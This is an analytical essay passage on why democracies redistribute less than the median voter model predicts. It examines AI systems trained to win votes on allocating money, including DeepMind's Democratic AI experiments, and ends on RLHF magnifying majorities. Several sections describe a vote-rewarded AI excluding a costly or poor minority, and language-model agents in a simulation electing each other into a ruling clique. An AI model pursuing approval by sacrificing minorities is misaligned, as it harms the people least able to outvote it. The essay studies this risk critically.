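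Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Early studies measured targeting by who received the money, but a child benefit paid to every family will look targeted by that measure if families with children tend to be poor. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël looked at the rules instead, including how much of the spending was means-tested. They found that more universal countries spent more, and that their higher spending reduced poverty. Wim Van Lancker and Natascha Van Mechelen also looked at the rules, but only for child benefits in 26 European countries. They found that more targeting went with larger reductions in child poverty, and that budgets were no smaller. The countries that reduced child poverty most paid something to every family and more to poor ones.

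The evidence is weakest for the political part of Korpi and Palme's argument. They thought targeting would ally the middle class with the rich, while universal benefits would ally it with workers. Gugushvili and Laenen find that support for redistribution tends to be lower where means tests are common, but that the classes divide over it in much the same way everywhere. Voters who get nothing from a benefit don't always abandon the poor, either. Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut means-tested programmes less than universal ones, partly because they didn't want to seem hostile to the poor.

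In data from 28 rich countries, Coady finds strong support for the paradox in social insurance, which is mostly pensions, but little in assistance for people in need. Targeting may therefore be fairly safe for a modest programme in a country where the middle class already gets a good pension, but it would be rash to assume the same for a country's whole welfare system. Comparisons between countries can't establish whether universal benefits reduce inequality, because a strong sense of solidarity may lead countries to choose both universal benefits and low inequality.

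### The cheapest winning coalition

None of these models is about AI, but they suggest what would happen if developers trained a system to win votes and let it choose any allocation. This inference assumes that people vote for whichever proposal gives them more.

Suppose the system has £1,000 to divide among 100 people, who will vote between its proposal and an existing one that gives £8 to each of 60 people and £13 to each of the other 40. People switch only if they gain at least £2, so a vote costs £10 to win from the first group and £15 from the second. If the system is rewarded only for winning a majority, it can pay £10 to 51 people in the first group and has no incentive to help the other 49. If its reward grows with every vote, it will buy all 60 votes in the first group and then 26 in the second. It wins by 86 to 14, and the 14 people who get nothing all come from the group that used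 to receive more.

Whether this is unfair depends on who the 40 are. If they received £13 to cover the higher costs of a disability, the system has sacrificed people in need because satisfying them was expensive. If they were wealthy and received a generous subsidy, it has sacrificed some of the rich. The poorest could be cheap to satisfy, since people who receive nothing under the existing proposal may welcome a small sum. They would then be in the winning coalition, but the system would have no reason to pay them more than it took to get their votes.

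If developers kept replacing the existing proposal with the system's latest winner, training could cycle as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, and the final allocation would depend on when they stopped. Competition needn't be wasteful, however. *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* (Bierbrauer and Boyer, 2015) models politicians who maximise their share of the vote and can offer favours to chosen voters. These politicians adopt policies that maximise the total gain. But one of these policies can always win a majority against a welfare-maximising policy that might give more weight to the poor.

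Developers can block this kind of exclusion by restricting what the system may propose. If everyone must receive the same payment, the system can't buy some people's votes with other people's shares, although it can still choose a payment that suits the median voter better than the poorest. A requirement to treat people in the same circumstances alike is weaker, because the system could obey it and still favour homeowners by paying anyone who has a mortgage. Hiding people's circumstances from the system would make such targeting harder, but would also prevent it from recognising need. The AI that Koster and colleagues trained could see how much money each player started with, and the policy it found paid mainly the poorer majority.

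## Why democracies do not redistribute as the model predicts

The flat-tax model predicts that the further median income falls below the mean, the more a majority will redistribute. Sweden and the United States don't fit this very well. In the 1990s, they had similar income inequality before taxes and benefits, both scoring between 50 and 53 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). After taxes and cash benefits, Sweden scored 26 and the United States 42, as Milanovic reported in *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution* (2000).

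### Measuring redistribution

Many earlier tests had compared government spending with inequality in disposable income, which is what people have after taxes and benefits. Milanovic objected that disposable income already reflects whatever redistribution has taken place, so it can't explain why voters chose that redistribution. He also objected that a government can tax and spend heavily while returning the money to the people who paid it. He instead ranked people by market income, meaning income before taxes and benefits, and measured how much the bottom half's share of income rose after taxes and benefits.

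His results, from 79 surveys in 24 countries, nearly all of them democracies, seemed to support the model. On average, the bottom half received 19% of market income and had 32% of disposable income. Where its market share was one percentage point lower, redistribution raised its share by about one point more, offsetting the difference.

Part of Milanovic's result is arithmetic. When the revenue from a flat tax is paid out equally to everyone, the Gini index falls by a percentage equal to the tax rate. A tax of one third cuts a Gini of 45 to 30 and a Gini of 30 to 20. The more unequal country appears to redistribute more, 15 points rather than 10, although its voters chose the same tax. Luebker (2012), in *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty*, argues that the model's prediction is about relative redistribution, so the percentage fall is the better measure. But the arithmetic doesn't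 explain all of the result. If every country had redistributed at the average rate, a bottom half with a one-point lower share of market income would have gained only about 0.4 points more.

Redistribution can also rise without any vote. When people lose their jobs, market incomes become more unequal and unemployment benefits automatically pay out more, so Huber and colleagues warn against counting such increases as support for the model. Pensions cause a similar problem, because many retired people have almost no market income and look destitute before their pensions are counted. When Milanovic counted pensions as market income, the bottom half's average gain from redistribution fell from 12.4 points to 6. When the bottom half's share of market income was one point lower, it now gained only 0.7 points more.

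In the model, redistribution should rise because the median voter gains from it. Milanovic found that in 49 of 68 surveys, the tenth of the population just below the median paid more in direct taxes than it received in cash. A selfish voter in that position should want no tax at all. This group may still have gained overall, since his figures leave out services such as schools and hospitals. People in the middle did better out of redistribution where they started further behind, but this pattern almost disappeared when he left out pensions. His evidence therefore supports the model's prediction better than it supports the model's explanation for it.

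### Comparing countries and following them over time

The most damaging result for the model comes from *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard*, a 2025 paper by Itay Machtei, Evelyne Huber and John Stephens. It found that the higher the mean income was relative to the median, the less a country redistributed. The paper covers rich democracies from 1963 to 2019, with 589 country-years (one country's figures for one year). A 2023 version, with 504 country-years from 21 countries, found the same pattern. In that version, Huber and colleagues left out every household with an elderly member, which removes most of the pension problem. They measured redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and benefits reduced the Gini index, and controlled for unemployment.

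They conclude that this directly refutes the model's premise. This conclusion may be too strong, because their method mostly compares countries with each other. Lasting differences between countries account for 78% of the variation in redistribution in the 2023 data, and any of these differences might explain why unequal countries redistribute less. The researchers reply that the theories should explain differences between countries. Even so, comparing countries is little help in understanding how voters respond when their own country becomes more unequal.

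In *One Dollar, One Vote*, Karabarbounis (2010) followed 14 rich countries from 1975 to 2001. He compared social spending with the earnings, relative to the mean, of full-time workers at the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. The median worker's earnings alone had no reliable connection with spending. When he included all three workers' earnings, the results matched the model's prediction. A 10% rise in the median worker's earnings relative to the mean went with a fall in spending of about 3% of national income, from an average of 21%.

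But spending also depended on the incomes of the other two workers. It fell by about 2% of national income if the worker at the 90th percentile became 10% richer, and by about the same if the worker at the 10th became 10% poorer. In the Meltzer–Richard model, neither change should affect spending unless it also changes the median income relative to the mean. Karabarbounis calls this pattern "one dollar, one vote", because policy shifts towards what a group wants as the group gets richer. If he is right, the poorest lose support as they become poorer and need it more. The results for rich and poor held up in most of his checks, but the result for the median was more fragile.

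The evidence from American states, which are more alike than countries are, is also mixed. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* followed the states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support for the model. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (Luo 2021) found that states collected less tax when income from capital became more unequal, perhaps because such income is hard to tax, so voters who have none gain less from a higher rate. Boskin and colleagues' finding that American policy cushions the middle fifth most is still good evidence that the middle has unusual influence, even if the tax doesn't rise with inequality as the model predicts.

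### Do voters want more than they get?

All these tests assume that people vote for whatever would raise their own income. Corneo and Neher (2015), in *Democratic redistribution and rule of the majority*, dropped this assumption and used surveys in which people state their preference on a ten-point scale, from making incomes more equal to having larger differences as incentives. They treated the two middle answers as satisfaction with the current amount of redistribution.

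The median answer was one of these two in 94 of 163 surveys in democracies, or 58%, compared with 39% of surveys elsewhere. In the other 69 democratic surveys, the median voter wanted more equality in 26 and less in 43, so too little redistribution was less common than too much. The people who gave the median answer rarely had the median income, so a democracy can depart from the Meltzer–Richard model's prediction and still do what its median voter wants.

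This evidence does not prove that majorities get their way. Some people probably pick a middle answer because they have no opinion, and people who badly underestimate inequality may be content with policies they would reject if they knew its true extent.

Corneo and Neher attribute many of the mismatches to elections that bundle redistribution with other issues. Suppose one party offers higher benefits and looser immigration rules, and its rival offers neither. A voter who wants higher benefits but opposes looser immigration rules may choose the rival. The parties then compete for voters with moderate views on immigration, and offer the amount of redistribution those voters want.

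To test this, Corneo and Neher found the people in each country with median views on social values, such as whether order matters more than free speech. They then measured the gap between how much redistribution these people wanted on average and how much the median voter wanted. They estimated that the median voter had a 95% chance of being satisfied where there was no gap, and a 6% chance where the gap was one point on the scale.

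Bundling is plausible, but these figures probably overstate its effect, which is suspiciously large. When opinion is lopsided, the average on a ten-point scale is usually closer to the middle than the median is. A gap would therefore tend to appear wherever the median voter was dissatisfied, even if social values had nothing to do with it.

### Who votes

*The Politics of Inequality* (2024), a United Nations Development Programme paper, divides explanations for weak redistribution into those where voters don't demand it and those where something stops governments from supplying it. Low turnout among the poor fits partly into both groups, because people who don't vote may want redistribution without giving politicians a reason to provide it.

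Turnout had the strongest association with redistribution of all the factors Huber and colleagues tested. Yet Corneo and Neher found that turnout explained little. When they removed likely non-voters, about 16% of respondents, the median answer barely moved. Richer and better-educated people were more likely to vote, but their preferences didn't differ enough from other people's to matter much. However, the survey asked about a hypothetical election tomorrow, so it probably counted as voters many people who intend to vote and then don't.

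Lane Kenworthy and Jonas Pontusson treat turnout as a measure of how well low-paid workers have been organised, usually by unions and parties. If those organisations also press for benefits between elections, countries with high turnout would redistribute more even if the extra votes had no effect on policy.

### Whose wishes policy follows

Governments may also pay more attention to the rich. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens compared Americans' opinions on proposed policies with what the government later did. Rich and poor largely agreed on about half of the proposals. When they disagreed, only the views of the rich predicted the outcome. Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

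One reply is that the United States may be unusual. *Rich Have a Slight Edge*, a 2024 study of about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries, also found that governments were more likely to adopt proposals supported by the rich than those supported by the poor, but the difference was small. The adoption rate for proposals supported by middle-income people fell in between.

Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) doubt that opinions on particular policies reliably show whose interests a government serves. Voters may know little about a tax bill and still choose the party that looks after people like them. Elkjaer and Iversen therefore looked at what each class received in 18 rich countries since the 1970s. The value of the middle class's benefits and services stayed remarkably stable as a share of the income of the rich. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rich have captured government.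 It doesn't support the Meltzer–Richard model either, which predicts that the middle class would demand a larger share as the income gap grew.

A third group of researchers, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2023), found in *Whose Preferences Matter for Redistribution* that redistribution most closely follows the wishes of the poor. They compared 93 countries using the same survey question as Corneo and Neher, and ranked people by income, education and social class. The wishes of the bottom 5% predicted how much a country redistributed better than those of the middle or top 5%. Where the bottom group's average wish for equality was one point higher on the scale, taxes and benefits reduced inequality by about six percentage points more. Including the wishes of the middle and top did not improve the prediction. Only 18% of the 140 leading economists they asked had guessed this result.

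A University of Zurich summary of the research suggests that policymakers respond to the poor on redistribution because it is the issue that matters most to them. But Maréchal and colleagues found the same pattern in countries that aren't democracies, so votes can't be the whole explanation. Causation could also run the other way, with generous benefits leading poor people to support redistribution.

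These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens looked at many issues in one country, while Maréchal and colleagues looked at one issue in many countries. The rich could win most arguments over banking or trade while governments still listened to the poor about benefits. But the poor may not always push for redistribution. In the 2026 podcast *Political inequality isn't responsible for economic inequality*, Grossmann discussed Andrew Taylor's finding that poor Americans don't make redistribution a priority and would rather have their representatives deal with local needs and constituents' problems.

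### What voters believe

People with modest incomes may oppose a tax because they expect to be richer by the time it applies. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that a majority can reasonably expect to have above-average incomes in future. Suppose 20 people in a town earn 40, 60 earn 90 and 20 earn 190, which makes the mean 100. By next year, 15 of the middle group will change places with 15 of the rich, and another 12 will change places with 12 of the poor. The town will be as unequal as before. But before anyone knows who will move, each member of the middle group has an expected income of 105, which is above the mean. The middle group and the rich could therefore defeat a tax starting next year by 80 votes to 20.

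This explanation works only if people don't mind risk much, because each member of the middle group also has a one-in-five chance of falling to 40 and may want the tax as insurance. Corneo and Neher note that earlier surveys linked people's views on redistribution to how much mobility they perceive. That makes the idea credible for individuals, but doesn't establish that it explains why some countries redistribute more than others.

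Voters may also misjudge how unequal their country is. *Preferences for redistribution policies among politicians and citizens* compares members of seven parliaments with the public. Citizens' views on redistribution were linked to mistaken beliefs about how concentrated wealth is, while politicians' views were much less so. But ideology and beliefs about fairness mattered most in both groups, so telling people the true figures might change fewer minds than hoped.

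Others may want to help the poor but not trust the government to do it. Rodemeier and Sun (2026) inferred from Americans' choices how much they cared about people with different incomes. People across the political spectrum cared strongly about the poor. Their concern implied far more progressive taxes than any existing political programme, yet they voted for less progressive policies than that. Liberals worried that the government would misuse the money, while conservatives objected to taxation as coercion. This is perhaps the best evidence that votes can understate how much people care about the poor, though it comes only from the United States.

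### Ethnic division and the shape of inequality

Voters may be less willing to pay for benefits that they think will go to another ethnic group. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser found that social spending in Europe and the United States was lower where populations were more divided. Karabarbounis found that inequality in the middle of the earnings distribution raised spending more in less divided societies, so the Meltzer–Richard model may fit those societies better.

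Researchers disagree about which divisions matter. According to Huber and colleagues, Kate Baldwin and John Huber compared three measures and found that only income gaps between ethnic groups were consistently associated with poorer public services. Few measures of division are comparable over time, so many studies use immigration as a rough substitute. Corneo and Neher found no connection between ethnic division and whether the median voter was satisfied. Division may therefore change what the majority wants without stopping the majority from getting it, which would not help a poor ethnic minority.

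Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson argue that the middle class sides with the poor or the rich, depending on which group is closer to it in income. Suppose a low earner makes 25 and a high earner makes 100. Measured by ratio, a median worker who makes 40 is closer to the low earner and should support redistribution, while one who makes 60 is closer to the high earner and should oppose it. Lupu and Pontusson found that, among rich countries, those where the middle class was closer to the poor redistributed more.

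With more data, Huber and colleagues found no such effect on overall redistribution, but did find more generous sickness and unemployment benefits in these countries. They suggest that many low earners live with someone who earns more. These people want protection if they lose their jobs, but their households may be too well off to gain from higher taxes. Karabarbounis's results also fit the theory poorly. The theory predicts that if the rich get richer while other incomes stay the same, the middle class will side more with the poor, but he found that spending fell.

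### Electoral systems and parties

Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue that proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, helps the poor find allies. Under a two-party system, middle-class voters can't be sure that either party will keep its promises. If the left-wing party breaks them, it might tax the middle class to help the poor, whereas if the right-wing party does, the middle class only loses some benefits. Many therefore vote for the right as the safer option. Under proportional representation, the middle class can have its own party, which can join the poor's party in taxing the rich and insist on a share of the money.

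Iversen and Soskice found that countries with proportional representation had fewer right-leaning governments and redistributed more. Huber and colleagues found this too, but the direct connection between proportional representation and redistribution was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for factors such as turnout and unemployment. The connection with generous sickness and unemployment benefits remained significant.

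Huber and colleagues put most weight on unions and left-wing parties. Union membership and the left's share of government since 1946 together accounted for 42% of the variation in redistribution. But Haselmayer and Horn, in *(When) Do Parties Affect Economic Inequality?*, reviewed 30 years of research on whether a government's ideology affects inequality and found it divided, leaning towards no. Voters who want redistribution are also more likely to elect left-wing governments, so some of the apparent effect of parties may be the effect of public opinion.

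Márquez Romo and Marcos-Marné argue in *Rising inequality undermines policy-makers’ support for redistribution in Latin America* that inequality can make governing elites less supportive of redistribution even when the public wants more of it.

### Which explanations would apply to an AI trained on votes

Suppose developers trained an AI to write tax and benefit packages, rewarded it for winning votes, and put the winning package into effect. The evidence for these explanations comes from human governments, so any claim about which would still apply is an inference.

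Obstacles to redistribution that affect how people vote would probably persist under an AI trained for majority approval. People who expect to become rich, underestimate inequality or resent another ethnic group would vote according to those views, and the AI would learn to satisfy them. A middle class that feels closer to the rich than to the poor would still vote with the rich. The effect of distrust is harder to predict, because someone who objects to how politicians spend money might trust an AI either more or less than they trust politicians.

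Who takes part would matter at least as much as in an election, because the AI could learn only from the votes it received. Bundling would also remain a problem if people judged whole packages of policies, since the AI might win approval for a meager benefit by attaching it to a popular policy on another issue. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people about each issue separately, which rarely happens in elections.

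Explanations that depend on politicians might not apply to an AI trained for majority approval. If the package people vote on is the one that takes effect, the middle class needn't fear that a party will break its promises afterwards. The rich would have no legislators to lobby or candidates to fund, although they could lobby the AI's developers or pay for advertising to sway voters.

Even so, taking politicians out of the process might not help the poorest. Unions and left-wing parties, which are among the factors most strongly associated with redistribution in Huber and colleagues' data, would also lose their usual role. A party can put a benefit for the poorest on the agenda before most voters want it and defend it when it is unpopular, but an AI rewarded only for votes would not be rewarded for doing either.

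## An AI trained to win votes on sharing money

In the Democratic AI experiments, Koster and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, rewarded an AI for winning votes on how to share money, though in a small game rather than a tax system. In most of the games, three poorer players could outvote a rich one, so the results are fairly direct evidence about how a rich minority fares and much weaker evidence about a poor one.

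### The investment game

Four people play for ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. They earn real money according to how many coins they end up with.

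Koster and colleagues started with three rules drawn from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A player who adds a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player earns more by keeping everything and taking a share of what others contribute. When people played under this rule, contributions fell over the ten rounds. A libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player puts in, which gives everyone a reason to contribute but does nothing for players who start with little. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their coins that they contribute, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

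Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. Under the libertarian rule, the rich player gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. Under both egalitarian rules, everyone gets 6.4, so the rich player would have done better to keep the 10 coins. In the experiment, poorer players soon learned to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule. Rich players did not, and they contributed less when the others were poorer.

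Players can always keep their coins, so no rule can force them to end up with less than they would have without a fund. But without a fund, a player who starts with 10 coins ends up with five times as much as one who starts with 2.

### Training on simulated voters

Training the AI on live games would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They trained neural networks on about 4,800 pilot games to predict how much a person would contribute, given what had happened so far.

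The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much a rule paid them relative to the coins they started with. Each simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with this probability:

1/(1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

Here R is the player's total payout from the fund over ten rounds, divided by the number of coins they receive each round. If the two rules pay the same, the player is equally likely to vote for either. As one rule's advantage grows, the player becomes almost certain to vote for it.

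In each of 10,000 training steps, simulated players played games under the AI's rule and under a fixed rival rule, then voted, and the researchers adjusted the AI to increase its average number of votes. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival because it had beaten every other rule in a simulated tournament, making it the Condorcet winner. After trying the AI's rule on real people, the researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and trained the AI again.

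The AI received only the number of coins each player was given and contributed in the current round. It had to pay two players the same amount if their numbers were the same. This prevented it from winning two poor players' votes by giving them a third poor player's money, as a system designed to win a majority with as little money as possible might do. It could still treat the rich player differently from everyone else.

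### What it learned and who voted for it

The AI's rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, describes the rule as a compromise. Taking too much from the rich player would have shrunk the fund, while taking nothing would have benefited only that one player out of four.

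New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for one of them. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule in the two most unequal settings, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins. Koster and colleagues report that it won 47.4% of the vote in those settings, but the vote counts in their chart come to 48.8%.

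Much of the AI rule's overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from games in which all four players had 10 coins. The AI's rule won 64.5% of votes in those games, but only about 52% in the unequal games.

The published counts also separate the rich player's votes from the other three players' votes. In the unequal games, these were the shares that voted for the AI's rule:

| Rival rule | Rich players | Poorer players |
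|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 56% | 50% |

Rich players preferred the libertarian rule to the AI's rule by more than three to one, but the poorer players outvoted them. By the rich players' own judgment, the rule the majority chose left them worse off than another feasible rule would have. Many rich players also preferred the strict egalitarian rule to the AI's, perhaps because it let them keep their coins and still collect a quarter of the fund.

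The poorest players didn't always favour the AI's rule either, even though they made up three quarters of the group and the AI was trained to win votes. When they had only 2 coins each, 41% of them preferred the AI's rule to the liberal egalitarian one, compared with 61% of the rich players they played with. In simulations of this setting, the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best available, so the AI had little room to improve on it.

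People who tried to win votes did worse than the AI. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In new groups of one player with 10 coins and three with 4, players preferred the AI's rule to the human referees' choices about 62% of the time. The referees had been less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and hadn't rewarded poorer players enough for giving generously from the little they had.

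The experiments ended with a few bonus rounds and used a lottery, not a majority vote, to choose which rule governed them. Each rule's chance of being chosen was equal to its share of the votes, so a rich player who lost by three votes to one still had a 25% chance of getting their way. The lottery removed any reason to vote strategically, but it also gave the minority a protection that an ordinary election would not.

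### Why the rich player still gets paid

Koster and colleagues trained a second AI in the same way, but with simulated players who pursued their own return instead of imitating people. After each round, these players changed their contributions in whichever direction would have earned them more. In unequal games, the second AI, unlike the first, learned to pay mainly the three poorer players and neglect the rich one.

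Rich human players soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less in total than under the first AI's rule. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the first AI's rule. Koster and colleagues conclude that people don't want a policy that serves only the less well-off majority, because it ends up hurting that majority too.

The vote counts support this conclusion less strongly where inequality was greatest. In the two most unequal settings, only 48% of the poorer players preferred the first AI's rule, compared with 63% in the two less unequal ones. Losing the rich player's contributions may have reduced the total, but the neglectful rule may have remained almost as attractive to the people it favoured.

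Even so, the others needed the rich player's contributions. Suppose again that one player has 10 coins and the others have 2. If everyone contributes everything and the poorer three take the whole fund, they get about 8.5 coins each. But the rich player will then contribute nothing in the next round, and the others will get only 3.2 each. They would do better to pay the rich player slightly more than 10 coins for contributing 10, which would leave them with about 5.2 each. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) notes that in the same game, a rule that redistributes too much discourages the rich player from contributing and leaves less to redistribute.

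A poor minority has much less to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. If the rich players take the whole fund and the poor player stops contributing, the rich players still get 16 coins each. They could get about 16.4 each by paying the poor player slightly more than 2 coins a round to contribute 2. That is enough to make contributing worthwhile for the poor player, but far less than the 12.8 coins an equal division of the fund would pay.

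Withholding protects what people already have. High earners have a similar protection in the Meltzer–Richard model because they can work less when taxes rise, but people with no income have no work to cut back.

### Counting votes instead of victories

The first AI's reward was the average number of votes, not the chance of winning a majority. Suppose one rule always wins three votes out of four and never wins the fourth, while another has an 80% chance of winning each vote. The second rule gets 3.2 votes on average, so an AI rewarded for every vote would choose it. An AI rewarded only for getting at least three votes would choose the first rule, because the second reaches three only 82% of the time. When every vote is rewarded, winning the fourth player's vote also increases the AI's reward.

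In the probabilistic voting model that the economists Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull published in 1987, parties can't be sure how anyone will vote, because people care about things besides money that the parties can't observe. Offering people more money makes them more likely to vote for a party but doesn't guarantee their votes.

A party that wants as many votes as possible will therefore give money to the people whose votes respond most to it. As those people get richer, an extra pound matters less to them, so the party eventually does better by giving it to someone else. With a fixed sum to divide, the party has found the best division when this quantity is the same for every group:

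s × u′(c)

Here c is how much money each member of the group has, and u′(c) is how much an extra pound adds to their wellbeing. The responsiveness, s, is how much a small gain in wellbeing raises their chance of voting for the party.

If s is the same for everyone, the party divides the money so that an extra pound would do equal good wherever it went. This division also maximises average wellbeing. A larger group has more votes to win but also more people to pay, so a group's size doesn't affect how much each member gets, and a minority isn't at a disadvantage merely for being small.

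Groups lose out if their votes are hard to sway. Suppose a party has £1,000 to divide among 100 people who have no other money, and an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. If everyone is equally easy to sway, each person gets £10. If 20 of them are half as easy to sway, perhaps because they vote mainly on religious grounds, they get about £5.60 each, while the other 80 get about £11.10. People who would never change their vote get nothing, whether they are loyal supporters or committed opponents.

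This is more hopeful for the poorest than the Meltzer–Richard model, in which greater need doesn't change the tax. If poor people's votes respond strongly to money because they need it more, a system that counts every vote gains votes by giving them more. But this works only while their votes are uncertain. Once a poor person is almost sure to vote for the system's proposal, giving them more wins almost no extra support, however much they still need it.

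In Koster and colleagues' simulations, extra money swayed poorer voters more than richer ones. One extra coin over a whole game made an undecided player who received 2 coins a round about 17 percentage points more likely to vote for the AI's rule, but made an undecided player who received 10 only 3.5 points more likely. There were therefore two reasons for the AI to favour the poorer players: they had three of the four votes, and winning each of those votes could take as little as a fifth of the money needed to win the richer player's. We can't tell from the experiments how much each reason mattered.

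### Later experiments

An AI trained against one fixed rival might still lose to some other rule. Balaguer and colleagues instead trained an AI by having it compete for votes against copies of itself in the same game. When people can divide money freely, such a contest can cycle without settling on a winner, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cara. Here, each new version beat all the earlier ones in simulation, and the gains had almost disappeared by the seventh. This is probably because the AI, like the first, had to treat players with the same coins and contributions alike, so it couldn't keep switching between coalitions of poor players.

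The AI ended up with much the same rule as the original one. It won 54.3% of real votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It also became harsher towards rich players who gave nothing. In one test case, such a player's share of the fund fell from about 17% in the fourth version to 6% in the seventh. Balaguer and colleagues warn that a policy shaped by votes is only as good as the democratic process behind it, and mention dictatorship of the majority as one way it can fail.

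*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported something close to that failure in a simulated economy. Language models played workers who held regular elections to decide which of them would set taxes. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other, leaving the third as a persistent minority with wellbeing about 25% lower than theirs. In a run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year. These were individual runs with a small language model and no human voters, so they illustrate how a ruling clique can form but don't measure how often one would.

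Other recent projects have moved away from votes. The AI in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) is designed to maximise the sum of everyone's returns. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach in a new game, where four people received money from a common pool and chose how much to put back. In the first experiment, the AI earned players about 150% more than the best of three simple rules. That rule paid people in proportion to what they put back, and anyone who put back nothing was often shut out for the rest of the game. The AI usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds, and its results were much more equal.

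Koster, Pîslar and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule based on what the AI had learned. This rule shared money roughly in proportion to contributions until the pool was almost full, then more equally. In the largest comparison, a retrained AI generated more money in total, but players found the simpler rule fairer and easier to understand, and clearly preferred to play under it again. The researchers had explained the simpler rule to players in at least one experiment, which may partly explain its popularity. Still, maximising total money can miss things that people care about and would express in a vote.

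An AI that maximises total money does not consistently protect people when resources are scarce. The one in this experiment shared more equally when the pool was full and became more punitive when it ran low. By contrast, the AI in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which allocated resources among people connected in a network, moved towards equal sharing when resources were low.

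### Three rich players and one poor one

Koster and colleagues write that the danger of majority tyranny in their method has no straightforward solution, though they suggest that developers could add constraints to the objective to protect particular groups. Their results can't show how serious the danger is for a poor minority, because the disadvantaged players were the majority in every unequal game they put to a vote.

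The missing test would give three players 10 coins each and the fourth player 2. Researchers would have to train the AI again for this game, because the original AI learned how to treat poorer players when they had three of the four votes. Some of the data they need already exists in about 300 pilot games that gave players 10, 9, 8 and 3 coins, which the researchers used to train the simulated players.

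If every player contributed all their coins, the liberal egalitarian rule would pay each of them 12.8 coins a round, while the libertarian rule would pay each rich player 16 and the poor player 3.2. We can use the formula for simulated votes to estimate what an AI competing against the liberal egalitarian rule might learn.

An AI that copied its rival exactly would win two votes on average, because each player would be equally likely to vote for either. If it took four coins from the rich players over the whole game and gave them to the poor one, it would average 2.3 votes. The poor player would be almost certain to vote for it, and the rich players would hardly notice the loss. But if the AI gave the poor player nothing and divided the money among the rich, it would win almost three votes. The poor player would presumably stop contributing, which would cost each rich player only about one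 coin a round.

Excluding the poor player would therefore win the most votes, but training might not lead the AI to do this. Training adjusts the AI in small steps, and taking a few coins from the poor player would at first lose more votes than it gained. Depending on where training started, the AI could end up treating the poor player slightly better than its rival did, or excluding that player entirely.

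The votes of real people are also hard to predict. If rich and poor players chose between the AI's original rule and the libertarian rule as they did before, but each group had three rich players and one poor one, the AI's rule would win only about 36% of the vote. But rich players might be more generous in the new game, because supporting one poor player costs them less. When everyone contributes everything, moving from the libertarian to the liberal egalitarian rule costs a rich player 9.6 coins a round if the other three players have 2 coins each, but only 3.2 if just one of them does.

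Suppose the retrained AI paid the poor player little more than 2 coins a round, and the rich players voted for its rule. This would be strong evidence that the original AI helped poorer players because they had most of the votes. The poor player would be no worse off than under the default, but far worse off than under the liberal egalitarian rule.

If the AI still paid the poor player generously, the rich players' votes would help explain why. If those players voted for its rule over one that paid them more, their sense of fairness would be protecting the minority. If they voted against it, the AI had probably been generous only because the simulated poor player's vote took so few coins to win. Researchers could check this by training another AI with simulated voters who respond equally to an extra coin, however many they start with.

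## How learning from comparisons can magnify a majority

The simulated players in the investment game voted by a logistic formula, and RLHF uses a similar formula in reverse. Developers start with people's choices between outputs and work back to the scores that best explain them. Those scores can preserve a 60–40 split in opinion exactly, but training a language model on them can turn it into 98–2.

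### From choices to rewards

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. Developers usually calculate the scores, called rewards, with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that someone chooses A over B as:

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. For the probability to be 60%, the rewards must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

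That gap would fit a single person who slightly prefers A and picks it six times in ten. It would also fit a population in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes RLHF as fitting its rewards to a "mythical" user who represents everybody. The rewards don't show whether the choices for B were occasional slips or came from a group that disagrees.

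### From rewards to answers

If developers trained the model only to earn the highest reward, it would always give answer A. This would happen even if people preferred A by just 51% to 49%, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, mainly to stop the trained model from exploiting errors in the rewards. Training then maximises:

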